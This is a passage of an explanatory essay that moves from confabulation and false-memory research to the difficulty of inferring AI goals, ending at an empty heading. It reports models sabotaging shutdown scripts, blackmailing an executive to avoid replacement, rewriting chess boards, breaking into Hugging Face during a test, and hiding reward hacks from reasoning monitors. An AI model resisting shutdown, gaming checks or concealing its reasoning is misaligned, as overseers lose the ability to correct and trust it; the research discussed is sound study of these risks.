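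The others explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account of one's own reasons or past without realising it is made up. The experimenters could recognise it because they knew which face the participant had picked, just as the onlookers in Bernheim's hypnosis experiment knew about the order. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

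They also compared the explanations people gave for switched faces with those they gave for faces they really had chosen. The British Psychological Society reported that the two sets didn't differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. This is a reason not to judge a patient's agreement by how heartfelt it sounds, but it doesn't show that the explanations for genuine choices were also false.

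The effect extends beyond photographs to taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) invited shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents. They asked the shoppers to taste or smell their choice again and explain why they had chosen it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and they missed at least half even when the alternatives were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

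### What people do know about their choices

The older evidence has problems. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* reviews other studies that offered people a choice of identical or similar things, from highlighter pens to chewing gum, and reports that they often found a preference for the middle. The rightward preference for stockings may therefore depend on something particular to that display. The shoppers may also have been right about their immediate reasons. If a woman felt the pairs in order and the last one seemed softest, she chose it because it seemed soft, even though it was no softer than the others and she didn't know why it felt different.

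Rothstein criticised another of their experiments on similar grounds. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent, and he acted warm in one and cold in the other. Viewers of the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while viewers of the cold one found them irritating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that liking or disliking the man had changed how people judged these features, although viewers often insisted that the features had made them like or dislike him. Rothstein answered that nobody can act cold without changing his mannerisms and the way he speaks, so the viewers may have understood themselves better than the experimenters did. This objection is strong for the mannerisms but weaker for the accent.

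*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) described the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's review as mixed. Researchers cited the review constantly, but no experimental programme was continuing its work.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people can explain themselves. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. The options varied on nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the traffic nearby. Afterwards participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies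 of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films.

Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when these people were excluded. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% got this entirely right, compared with the roughly 17% expected from guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that a well-informed outsider could know a person's reasons as well as that person does. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other people all of a participant's choices and paying them to work out the weights. These observers did worse than the choosers, by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers seem to have known something that their choices didn't reveal to others. The results would surprise many psychologists. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision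 scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

Morris and colleagues think earlier studies underestimated people partly because the researchers assumed everyone weighs all the attributes, when people often take shortcuts. In their own data, only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes. A person who truthfully said "I only looked at the kitchen" could have seemed confused to a researcher who assumed otherwise.

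These results don't show that the agreement of Habermas's patient confirms an interpretation. The participants could see the nine attributes, reported on their choices within minutes of making them, and knew from the start to notice how they were choosing. They also had no obvious reason to hide from themselves how much they cared about traffic. Even so, their accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the questionnaires on self-reflection and insight predicted who would be accurate. Feeling insightful is therefore a poor guide to being accurate, which counts against treating Freud's "assured conviction" as confirmation.

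*People confabulate with high confidence* suggests one way to reconcile the two bodies of evidence. It finds that people confabulate confidently when their decisions have only weak internal support. A shopper choosing between identical stockings has no real preference to report, while someone who hates traffic does. If this explains the difference, the man with the friends might be fairly reliable about his dread of being replaced, which he feels whenever Tom mentions the climbing partner. He would be much less reliable about how that dread began when he was three.

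### Remembering what someone else supplied

Freud wanted a patient's yes to be followed by new memories, but other people can supply such memories too. In Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell's 1995 lost-in-the-mall study, six of only 24 participants (25%) came to remember the false event, in full or in part. In 2023 Gillian Murphy and colleagues published a preregistered replication with 123 participants and classed 35% as having a false memory.

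Psychologists disagree about what these percentages measure. One participant might describe the mall, the crying and the stranger who helped, while another might say only that something like it seems familiar and that he would have been scared. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reexamined the replication's transcripts and argued that many of the 35% had recalled few of the suggested details. Some also seemed to be remembering a time when they really had got lost, as many children do.

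The dispute matters in court, where the issue may be whether a witness could have acquired an entire false memory of abuse. It matters less for judging an analyst's construction, because Freud didn't require a full memory. A patient who says "I can't quite see it, but I'm sure I felt abandoned" has given the analyst the agreement he hoped for. In both studies, some people expressed at least that much belief in an event that their relatives said had never happened.

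### The Ramona case

In 1994 a jury in Napa, California, heard a case about an accusation that had developed in therapy. Holly Ramona, a college student, had gone to a family counsellor in 1989 for help with bulimia. During treatment she began to have images of her father, Gary Ramona, sexually abusing her when she was a child. A psychiatrist then interviewed her under sodium amytal, a sedative that some people regarded as a truth drug, and she came to believe the memories were real. She confronted her father, who denied the abuse. He lost his marriage and his job as a winery executive.

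Gary Ramona sued the counsellor, the psychiatrist and the hospital. His lawyers argued that the counsellor told the family most people with bulimia had been sexually abused, which would have given Holly Ramona a theory and a reason to search for memories that fitted it. The jury found by ten votes to two that the defendants had negligently implanted or reinforced false memories, and awarded him $500,000. Holly Ramona had never accused her therapists of misleading her, and she continued to say that the abuse had happened.

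The reasoning behind the treatment resembled Freud's, although the treatment was not a psychoanalysis. She had a symptom, heard what usually causes it, produced memories that fitted the explanation and became convinced. The amytal interview was not an independent check, because it relied on the same person, after months of therapy and under a drug that can make people more suggestible. An analyst who followed Spence could have treated the images as a story about how she felt in her family. Once she and the people around her took them as a record of events, they became an accusation of a crime, which needed evidence from another source.

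The verdict doesn't show that memories recovered after a long gap are generally false. Ross Cheit, a political scientist, recalled in 1992 that an administrator at a boys' summer camp had molested him in the 1960s. He traced other victims and then the administrator, who admitted the abuse in a telephone call that Cheit recorded.

Elke Geraerts and colleagues looked for corroboration more systematically in 2007, searching for people who had heard about the abuse soon after it happened, for other victims of the same person and for confessions. They found support for 45% of the memories people had always had and 37% of those recovered outside therapy, but for none of the 16 recovered in therapy. If those 16 had been as easy to corroborate as the ones recovered outside therapy, the chance of finding support for none of them would have been about 0.63¹⁶, or less than one in a thousand.

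Abuse often leaves no witnesses, so some of the 16 memories without corroboration may still be accurate. People who recover memories in therapy may also differ from the others in ways that make corroboration harder to find. But the comparison is consistent with the worry about suggestion, and it gives a reason to ask where and when a memory returned before deciding how far to trust it.

### When agreement is worth something

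The man's "Yes, that's it" is weak evidence for the interpretation by itself, since he might well have said the same to the story about the house move. His analyst could test this by offering him that story too, though the test would work better with a patient who hadn't already heard the other one.

A remark, like any other clue, is stronger evidence if the man made it before the analyst had a theory. But he may still have got the idea from someone other than the analyst. Gagnon observed that Freud's first patients had no access to analytic literature, whereas a patient today may have picked up the idea of sibling rivalry from a magazine.

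Specific agreement helps mainly because someone can check it. If the man says that he spent three weeks at his aunt's house and that her dog bit him, the aunt can confirm or deny both. A vivid account that no one has checked is weak evidence, because people can also picture an imagined event in detail. If the aunt has already heard the theory about the baby, her support adds less because she isn't an independent witness.

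Specific disagreement should be treated the same way. A patient who says "No, I don't think so" might be resisting, as Freud supposed. But if he says "No, my mother was in hospital the year before my sister was born", he is making a claim about dates, which hospital records can settle whatever his unconscious motives for saying it. An analyst who treats both answers as resistance discards some of the best evidence a patient can give.

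## Inferring an AI system's goals from its behaviour

People also attribute motives to computer programs, especially large language models, to explain what they do. Developers train these models on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions and complete tasks. When a model misleads a user or disables a safeguard, someone usually says it wanted something. This is a goal attribution, the claim that a system behaves as it does because it pursues a certain outcome.

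Claims about an AI system's goals ought to be easier to test than an analyst's interpretations, because researchers can run the same model a thousand times, change one sentence in its instructions, and run it a thousand times more. An analyst cannot rerun the childhood of the man who drops his friends with the baby left out.

### What it means to say that a model wants to keep running

Suppose a model disables a script that was about to shut it down, and an engineer says the model wants to keep running. She may only be summarising what the model did. She may be predicting that it will avoid shutdown in other situations, perhaps by copying itself to another computer. Or she may be claiming that some state inside the model represents its continued running as an outcome to bring about, and that this state steers its behaviour.

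The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the use of such language for summary and prediction. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a computer opponent to rescue its threatened queen. She couldn't predict the move from the computer's wiring, but she can by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett thought that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way counts as having beliefs and desires. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) follows him in applying such terms to language models where they help to predict and explain behaviour, and makes no claim about consciousness.

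But successful predictions don't show that an internal representation of the goal steers the behaviour, because different mechanisms can produce the same moves. One chess program might search ahead and score the positions it finds, while another looks up each position in a huge table of grandmasters' games. Both will save their queens in familiar openings, but only the program that searches ahead will do so reliably in a position missing from the table. Dennett could reply that the lookup program then fails his test, so he would no longer attribute the goal to it. That is fair, but someone playing against it finds this out only after her prediction has failed. An engineer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it will behave in situations she hasn't tested, and that depends on the mechanism.

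### Maximising a reward and minimising its negative

Even a complete record of behaviour leaves the goal open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this while studying how a machine could learn what people value by watching them. They divided an agent into two parts. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

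p(R) = π

Suppose a model has one choice to make, and consider a reward function and its negative:

| Action | R | −R |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the script | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises R disables the script. An agent that minimises −R also disables it. The maximiser values staying on and acts sensibly. The minimiser values being shut down but always does the opposite of what would achieve it. To put this generally, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then:

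(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The two agents behave identically in every situation, so an observer can't distinguish them by watching longer. An agent that values nothing and has a fixed habit of disabling scripts would also behave the same way. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if the observer can assume any planner.

The minimiser sounds absurd, and most people would reject it in favour of a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that simplicity doesn't help. They measured it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program. A fixed habit with no values behind it is simpler than a realistic account of a person, which has to describe what she values and also how she forgets, procrastinates and misjudges. (Program length depends on the programming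 language, so they argue for this result only semi-formally.)

The same ambiguity affects the man with the friends. He may want closeness and keep defeating himself, or he may want solitude and be good at getting it. Freud's concept of reaction-formation deliberately reverses the apparent motive. He took Lanzer's fear that his father would suffer as a sign that Lanzer wished it.

The theorem doesn't affect summaries or predictions, because all these agents do the same things, but it matters when someone acts on the inferred goal. A helper who concluded that the man wants solitude might offer to block Tom's number. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an observer needs assumptions about what the agent values or how well it plans, which behaviour alone can't supply. People seem to share many such assumptions about each other, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. It is less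 clear that the same assumptions apply to a language model. The theorem also doesn't cover what evidence from inside a model might add.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, tested whether models would avoid being shut down. They worked with Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents. They gave each model simple maths problems and, partway through, notified it that its computer was going to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

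The researchers had not asked o3 to accept the shutdown in those runs. When they added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

Commentators objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model can't finish its problems once it has shut down. The Palisade researchers therefore wrote four clearer prompts. One asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". A second listed shutdown as a condition for stopping work on the task. A third added "IMPORTANT" and "YOU MUST", and the fourth, the most emphatic, also gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction". Sabotage became less common, but OpenAI's models still often did it. One of them, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of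 tests with the "even if" wording. The researchers had also made small changes to the set-up that increased resistance, mainly by moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

They then looked for signs of a survival drive. When they replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down", o3 resisted less but the other models didn't. When they warned that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would "never run again", resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. They took this as a hint of survival-oriented behaviour in some circumstances, but thought the models had probably identified the scenario as fictional.

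### Whether the instructions were unclear

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested the objection about conflicting instructions in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a similar environment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep using a command to request maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. After the third request, a message warned that the next one would trigger a shutdown. They counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made that next request immediately, so a run in which it looked around first and then complied counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times.

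| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown only after the task | 100% |

The two prompts that gave shutdown precedence also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. They didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they left room for a mild preference for self-preservation. (Even a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 1,000.)

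The authors found a further clue in Gemini's written reasoning. In 33% of the failures without an advance instruction, and 89% of the smaller number with one, the reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When a reader objected that the instruction to comply had been fairly clear, the authors compared the situation to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may suspect that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

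By then Palisade had published its results with clearer prompts. Google DeepMind tried those prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's own. A Palisade researcher later replied that Palisade had never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive, and that Nanda agreed that something like a drive to complete tasks explained much of it. But the researcher said that giving shutdown precedence "over all other instructions" had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* (December 2025) acknowledged that behavioural research mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but give less information about when and why it does so.

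Neither side of the dispute thinks these experiments demonstrate a general will to survive. They disagree more about how much clear instructions can fix, and about how worrying it is for a model to resist shutdown merely to finish a task. One critic argued in the comments that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so models don't need a separate survival drive to be dangerous. One author replied that if a sentence in the prompt can reliably override the behaviour, the problem is much easier to manage than a goal that persists across conversations.

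*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of Palisade's results for the twelve models that resisted less might be evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the finding that some models resist in some situations from the much stronger claim that future models will resist even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe.

### The innocent explanation is also a story

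The explanation "the model was confused" needs the same kind of test as "the model wanted to survive". It fits the transcripts, makes sense of the odd behaviour and reassures people, but those qualities don't make it true, just as they wouldn't make a psychoanalyst's story true.

In the DeepMind experiment, changing the prompt changed how often Gemini complied, so the wording was causally relevant. But an emphatic instruction could work by removing confusion or by outweighing a preference. Similarly, if a guest keeps taking the last slice of cake until the host forbids it, his obedience afterwards doesn't show whether he had misunderstood the house rules or just wanted the cake.

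Besides giving shutdown precedence, the prompt that reached 100% told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes accepted the shutdown by no longer issuing commands. Some of the failures in the 84% condition may therefore have been attempts to comply. This supports the innocent explanation, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the statement about precedence contributed to the improvement.

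Palisade has some evidence that misunderstood instructions don't explain every case of a model preventing shutdown. When its researchers asked models to repeat their instructions and report what they had done, some correctly copied the instruction to allow shutdown and then reported doing the opposite. Others misreported the instruction. These reports are weak evidence of what happened earlier, because the models wrote them afterwards.

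The two teams' results also seem to conflict, since threatening that the model would "never run again" increased resistance, while "wiped and replaced" had no effect. This may be because Google DeepMind added its threat to an instruction strong enough to hide a mild preference. Adding the same threat to the 84% version would be a more sensitive test. Researchers could compare its effect with that of an equally dramatic warning that doesn't mention the model's survival, such as that the computer holds the only copy of a student's exam. If both warnings increased resistance equally, the drama or the higher stakes would explain the increase better than a wish to survive.

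A commenter on Palisade's report tested another explanation. Developers train reasoning models on many problems whose answers a program can check, and reward correct answers. The commenter suspected that the models were behaving as if a hidden grader would still score them, and rewrote the prompt to say, roughly, that allowing the shutdown earned the points. Resistance fell to 0 of 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and 1 of 100 for codex-mini. When a line like "never run again" was added, the models resisted in at most 2 runs. The commenter had revised the prompt repeatedly using o4-mini and codex-mini, so the o3 result is the fairest. The new prompt also explained the commands more carefully, so the test doesn't show whether resistance fell because the instructions were clearer or because they resembled training.

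*Why did my model do that?* recommends changing prompts as the most effective check on a hypothesis about motive, but notes that it is difficult to know what a new prompt has changed. It also recommends combining methods that are unlikely to share the same errors. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives in a test environment can produce behaviour that looks interesting but only reflects the conflict, in which case the investigation does not uncover the model's motives.

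Researchers can often find an innocent explanation for an AI system's worrying behaviour. *Model Incrimination* (2026) gives confusion as one example, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports the criticism that seemingly concerning behaviour often has a benign cause. But unclear instructions don't explain every case. A reader commenting on *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?* quoted an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, although nobody had given them an explicit goal and the replacement would have had the same goal as they did. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the blackmail came from each of three possible causes: a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

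### Anecdotes about apes and models

The wish for a good story can affect the evidence before anyone interprets it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often an ape that signed all day would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim had also learned that he could eventually get an orange by signing almost anything about it.

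Summerfield and colleagues find a similar problem in a well-known story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. It supposedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a test designed to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. The full prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie. Readers of a psychoanalytic case report similarly lack a record of what led up to the striking moment it describes.

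Summerfield and colleagues also criticise studies for lacking proper comparisons. One report on models that cheated at chess counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a bad player also makes unexpected moves. But o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and they accept that the claim about o3 is justified.

They propose comparing shutdown studies with an innocuous case, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, then inform it that another is better, and see whether it wavers. If it wavered as often as models do about shutdown, the shutdown results might show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently. This control would be useful and easy to run. The shutdown results would still be a safety concern, though, because the agent would have disabled a safety mechanism even if it did so through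 inconsistency.

The complaint about anecdotes applies much less to Palisade than to the TaskRabbit story. Palisade counted its runs, varied the prompts and published the transcripts. But its counts measure how often models resisted, and people still have to infer why.

### Four mistakes about deception

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, distinguishes four mistakes researchers can make when they infer deception from a model's output. He starts with a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, although nothing in the program selects lies for their misleading effect. He then tests Gemma and Qwen, two models whose internal scores for each possible answer researchers can inspect.

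Deferred commitment is the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. Suppose a researcher tells a model to choose a number from one to ten secretly and reply only "DONE". When she later asks for the number, it answers "7". In Shkolnikov's version with ten numbered options, every run had the same text, and so the same internal state, up to the question. The answers were still spread across all ten options, so no particular choice could have existed before the question. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the instructions, the models assigned that answer about 99.9% probability. Freud's patients could similarly have produced a memory in response to his question.

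Selection misattribution is mistaking the answer that came out for the one the model favoured. A model scores the possible next words, and software often picks among them partly at random. Shkolnikov showed models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. Even when a model scored "yes" higher, the software sometimes picked "no". The software's settings usually ruled out the false answer, but where they didn't, about one sampled answer in five was false. A transcript containing the false answer would look the same whichever answer the model had favoured.

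A model may also favour a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. Shkolnikov uses the term "utility misattribution" for mistaking this for deceit. In his example, a model plays an automated trader that has profited from an inside tip. Denying the trade protects the profit, whereas confessing to a trade that never happened gains nothing. A model that made both errors equally often would just be inaccurate. To test whether the chance to mislead someone affected the answer, he varied whether the trader's manager already knew about the tip. The models' preference for concealment was higher when the manager didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is evidence that the chance to mislead mattered, though the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when he phrased the question negatively.

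Another of Shkolnikov's tests counts against greed, the obvious explanation. Telling the model to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains. He treats this comparison as exploratory because the models didn't represent the payoffs reliably enough. But it shows how an observer who saw only the version where concealment was profitable could attribute the wrong goal.

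Emergence misattribution is the mistake of assuming that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the audience, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. Summerfield and colleagues similarly compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly without being one. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave the trader a motive to conceal the tip with one that also explained how to conceal it. Adding the explanation raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the motive alone did not have the same effect. Any deception that remained without the explanation could still have come from patterns in the training text.

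Shkolnikov says that a system has agency only if an objective "belonging to the system itself" drives its behaviour, and he relies on Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it. That distinction supports asking whether an objective influenced the output, but it doesn't require the objective to have originated in the system. The man's dread of being replaced would still explain his silence if he had learned it from his parents, and a goal that a model acquired in training could steer its actions just as effectively. Where a goal came from matters for deciding whom to blame and how to prevent it, but whether the goal influences behaviour is a separate question.

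### A motive inferred from transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring here because the company was real. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents did it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

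The investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from what the agents had written while working, and they worded their conclusions cautiously. One section heading reads "Agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans". There was too much text to read unaided, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. According to passages quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one of GPT-5.6's summaries did not make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI agent to check, it suggested that the summary might have *overstated* the problem. They found no specific evidence that either had understated the problem intentionally. But the second opinion added little, as did the neighbour's letter if she was only repeating what the aunt had told her.

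Readers of the report disagreed about the agents' apparent belief that a grader would penalise answers they had found by an unintended route. One called the belief a confabulation, but withdrew the word after another pointed out that the test's published scoring code does penalise such answers. The code is an independent record, like the hospital records that could contradict a patient's analyst. It shows that the belief was reasonable, but not that it motivated what the agents did.

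Shkolnikov sees strong evidence of dangerous capability in the incident, but not of malicious motives belonging to the models, because the prompt supplied the agents' objective and the surrounding software kept calling on the models to continue. To test the motive that the investigators proposed, someone could tell the same model that nobody would check how it found its answers, and see whether it still tried to learn about the scoring. The investigators couldn't run this test on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

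## Comparing an AI system's account of itself with its internal workings

Researchers can ask a model why it did something and sometimes check its answer against the computation that produced the behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers asked it what 36 + 59 is, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

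The researchers found two computations running side by side inside the model. One estimated the size of the answer by adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 to get about 92. The other dealt only with last digits, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. The researchers found nothing corresponding to carrying a 1.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. A plausible explanation convinces its readers and gives a valid route to the answer, while a faithful one reports the process that actually produced the output. Claude's account of the sum is plausible because it describes a working method that most people learned at school. It is mostly unfaithful, although the model did combine the 6 and the 9.

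Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch exists because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do sums through a separate process that can produce quite different steps. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people do something similar, often explaining themselves with theories they have picked up from others.

Both methods give 95, so the researchers couldn't tell from the answer which one the model used. But they could change an internal step and see what happened. The same memorised "6 plus 9" rule is active when the model predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. The model normally predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" step with a "9 plus 9" step, it predicted 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

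### Explanations that read well

Cedro and Martens (2026) argue in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* that people understand a decision better from a narrative than from a list of numbers. They want AI explanations to connect causes to effects and to have a continuous structure, fluent language and a varied vocabulary. These qualities are close to what Spence meant by narrative truth.

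In one example, a 22-year-old renter wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car. Software scored how far each fact moved a model's prediction, giving +0.13 for the amount and −0.12 for the applicant's age. In the narrative version, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", then the applicant's age reduces the concern, and then renting reduces it further. The scores contain no such sequence. Whoever wrote the narrative supplied it, much as an analyst supplies the links between a patient's memories.

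Cedro and Martens propose seven automatic measures of narrative quality. One uses perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a language model finds a text. It compares the perplexity of the explanation with its sentences shuffled to its perplexity in the original order:

(shuffled − ordered) / ordered

A text with a perplexity of 20 in order and 30 when shuffled gets a narrative score of 0.5. A list of unrelated facts should score close to zero. But an invented story could score as well as an accurate one, because the score depends only on how well the sentences fit together. Cedro and Martens mention other methods for checking a text against the underlying scores, and they are right that few people can make much use of a column of decimals. But a company that chose its explanations by narrative score alone would be selecting for plausibility.

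Chacón Sartori shows that models' explanations can sound equally good whether or not they are right. In experiments on compiler optimisation and on tuning the training of other models, language models proposed changes and explained why they should work. When a model could observe little of what determined the result, its actions succeeded more often than its explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points, but when it could observe a good deal, its explanations were correct more often, by 30 points. The explanations stayed coherent throughout. They were about these tasks rather than the models' own workings, which are presumably no easier for a model to observe.

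### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning looks like better evidence than Claude's explanation of the sum, because it can influence the answer.

Levy and colleagues accept that it influences the answer but deny that it has to describe how the model reached it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the usual design each new token depends only on the text so far. If Sₖ is the text after k steps and M is the model, then

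Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where ⊕ means "add to the end". They compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when you lose your memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. You would write down whatever helped you to continue. Much of your thinking would never reach the board, and you might use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

A program may need the steps it writes down to reach its answer, even if they don't show how it used them. For example, a program can calculate the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, by working out each number from the earlier ones. It needs the 14 to reach the 42, but the list doesn't show how it combined the numbers. A different program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, subtracting 10 from each number before using it and from the last one before reporting it. It would work just as well, but a reader who took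 its notes literally would be wrong about every number.

This shows that useful notes can mislead, but not that a model's notes usually do. Models learn from ordinary English, which is some reason to expect the words in their reasoning to keep roughly their ordinary meanings.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its internal computation in some cases but not in others. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and this matched the traced computation. It can't calculate the cosine of 23,423 directly, and in one answer it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The tracing suggested that it had guessed. In another version, the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was about 0.8,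 apparently because it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's value for the cosine moved away from 0.8.

They also found that changing the user's suggested answer changed the result of the cosine reasoning but didn't stop the model from getting the square root right. Anyone can run that test without seeing inside the model. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 model did so in 39%.

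Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a model's written reasoning could affect its score. Reward hacks are ways of getting a high score that the developers didn't intend. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

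Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with those features, from 100 to 126. The model would then have mentioned about 80 hacks, down from 89, and left about 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest drop in hacks when the total had risen.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable Google run, where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. So the pressure on the reasoning probably made the model stop mentioning hacking. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar result in 2025, when a model they penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. A patient whose analyst winces at a topic may likewise stop bringing it up.

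Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found in 2025 that models struggled to keep a forbidden activity out of their reasoning when the task was too hard to do without writing down the steps. Reading the reasoning may catch less if models can do hard tasks with fewer written steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeated a press report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps.

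### Chatbots as therapy clients

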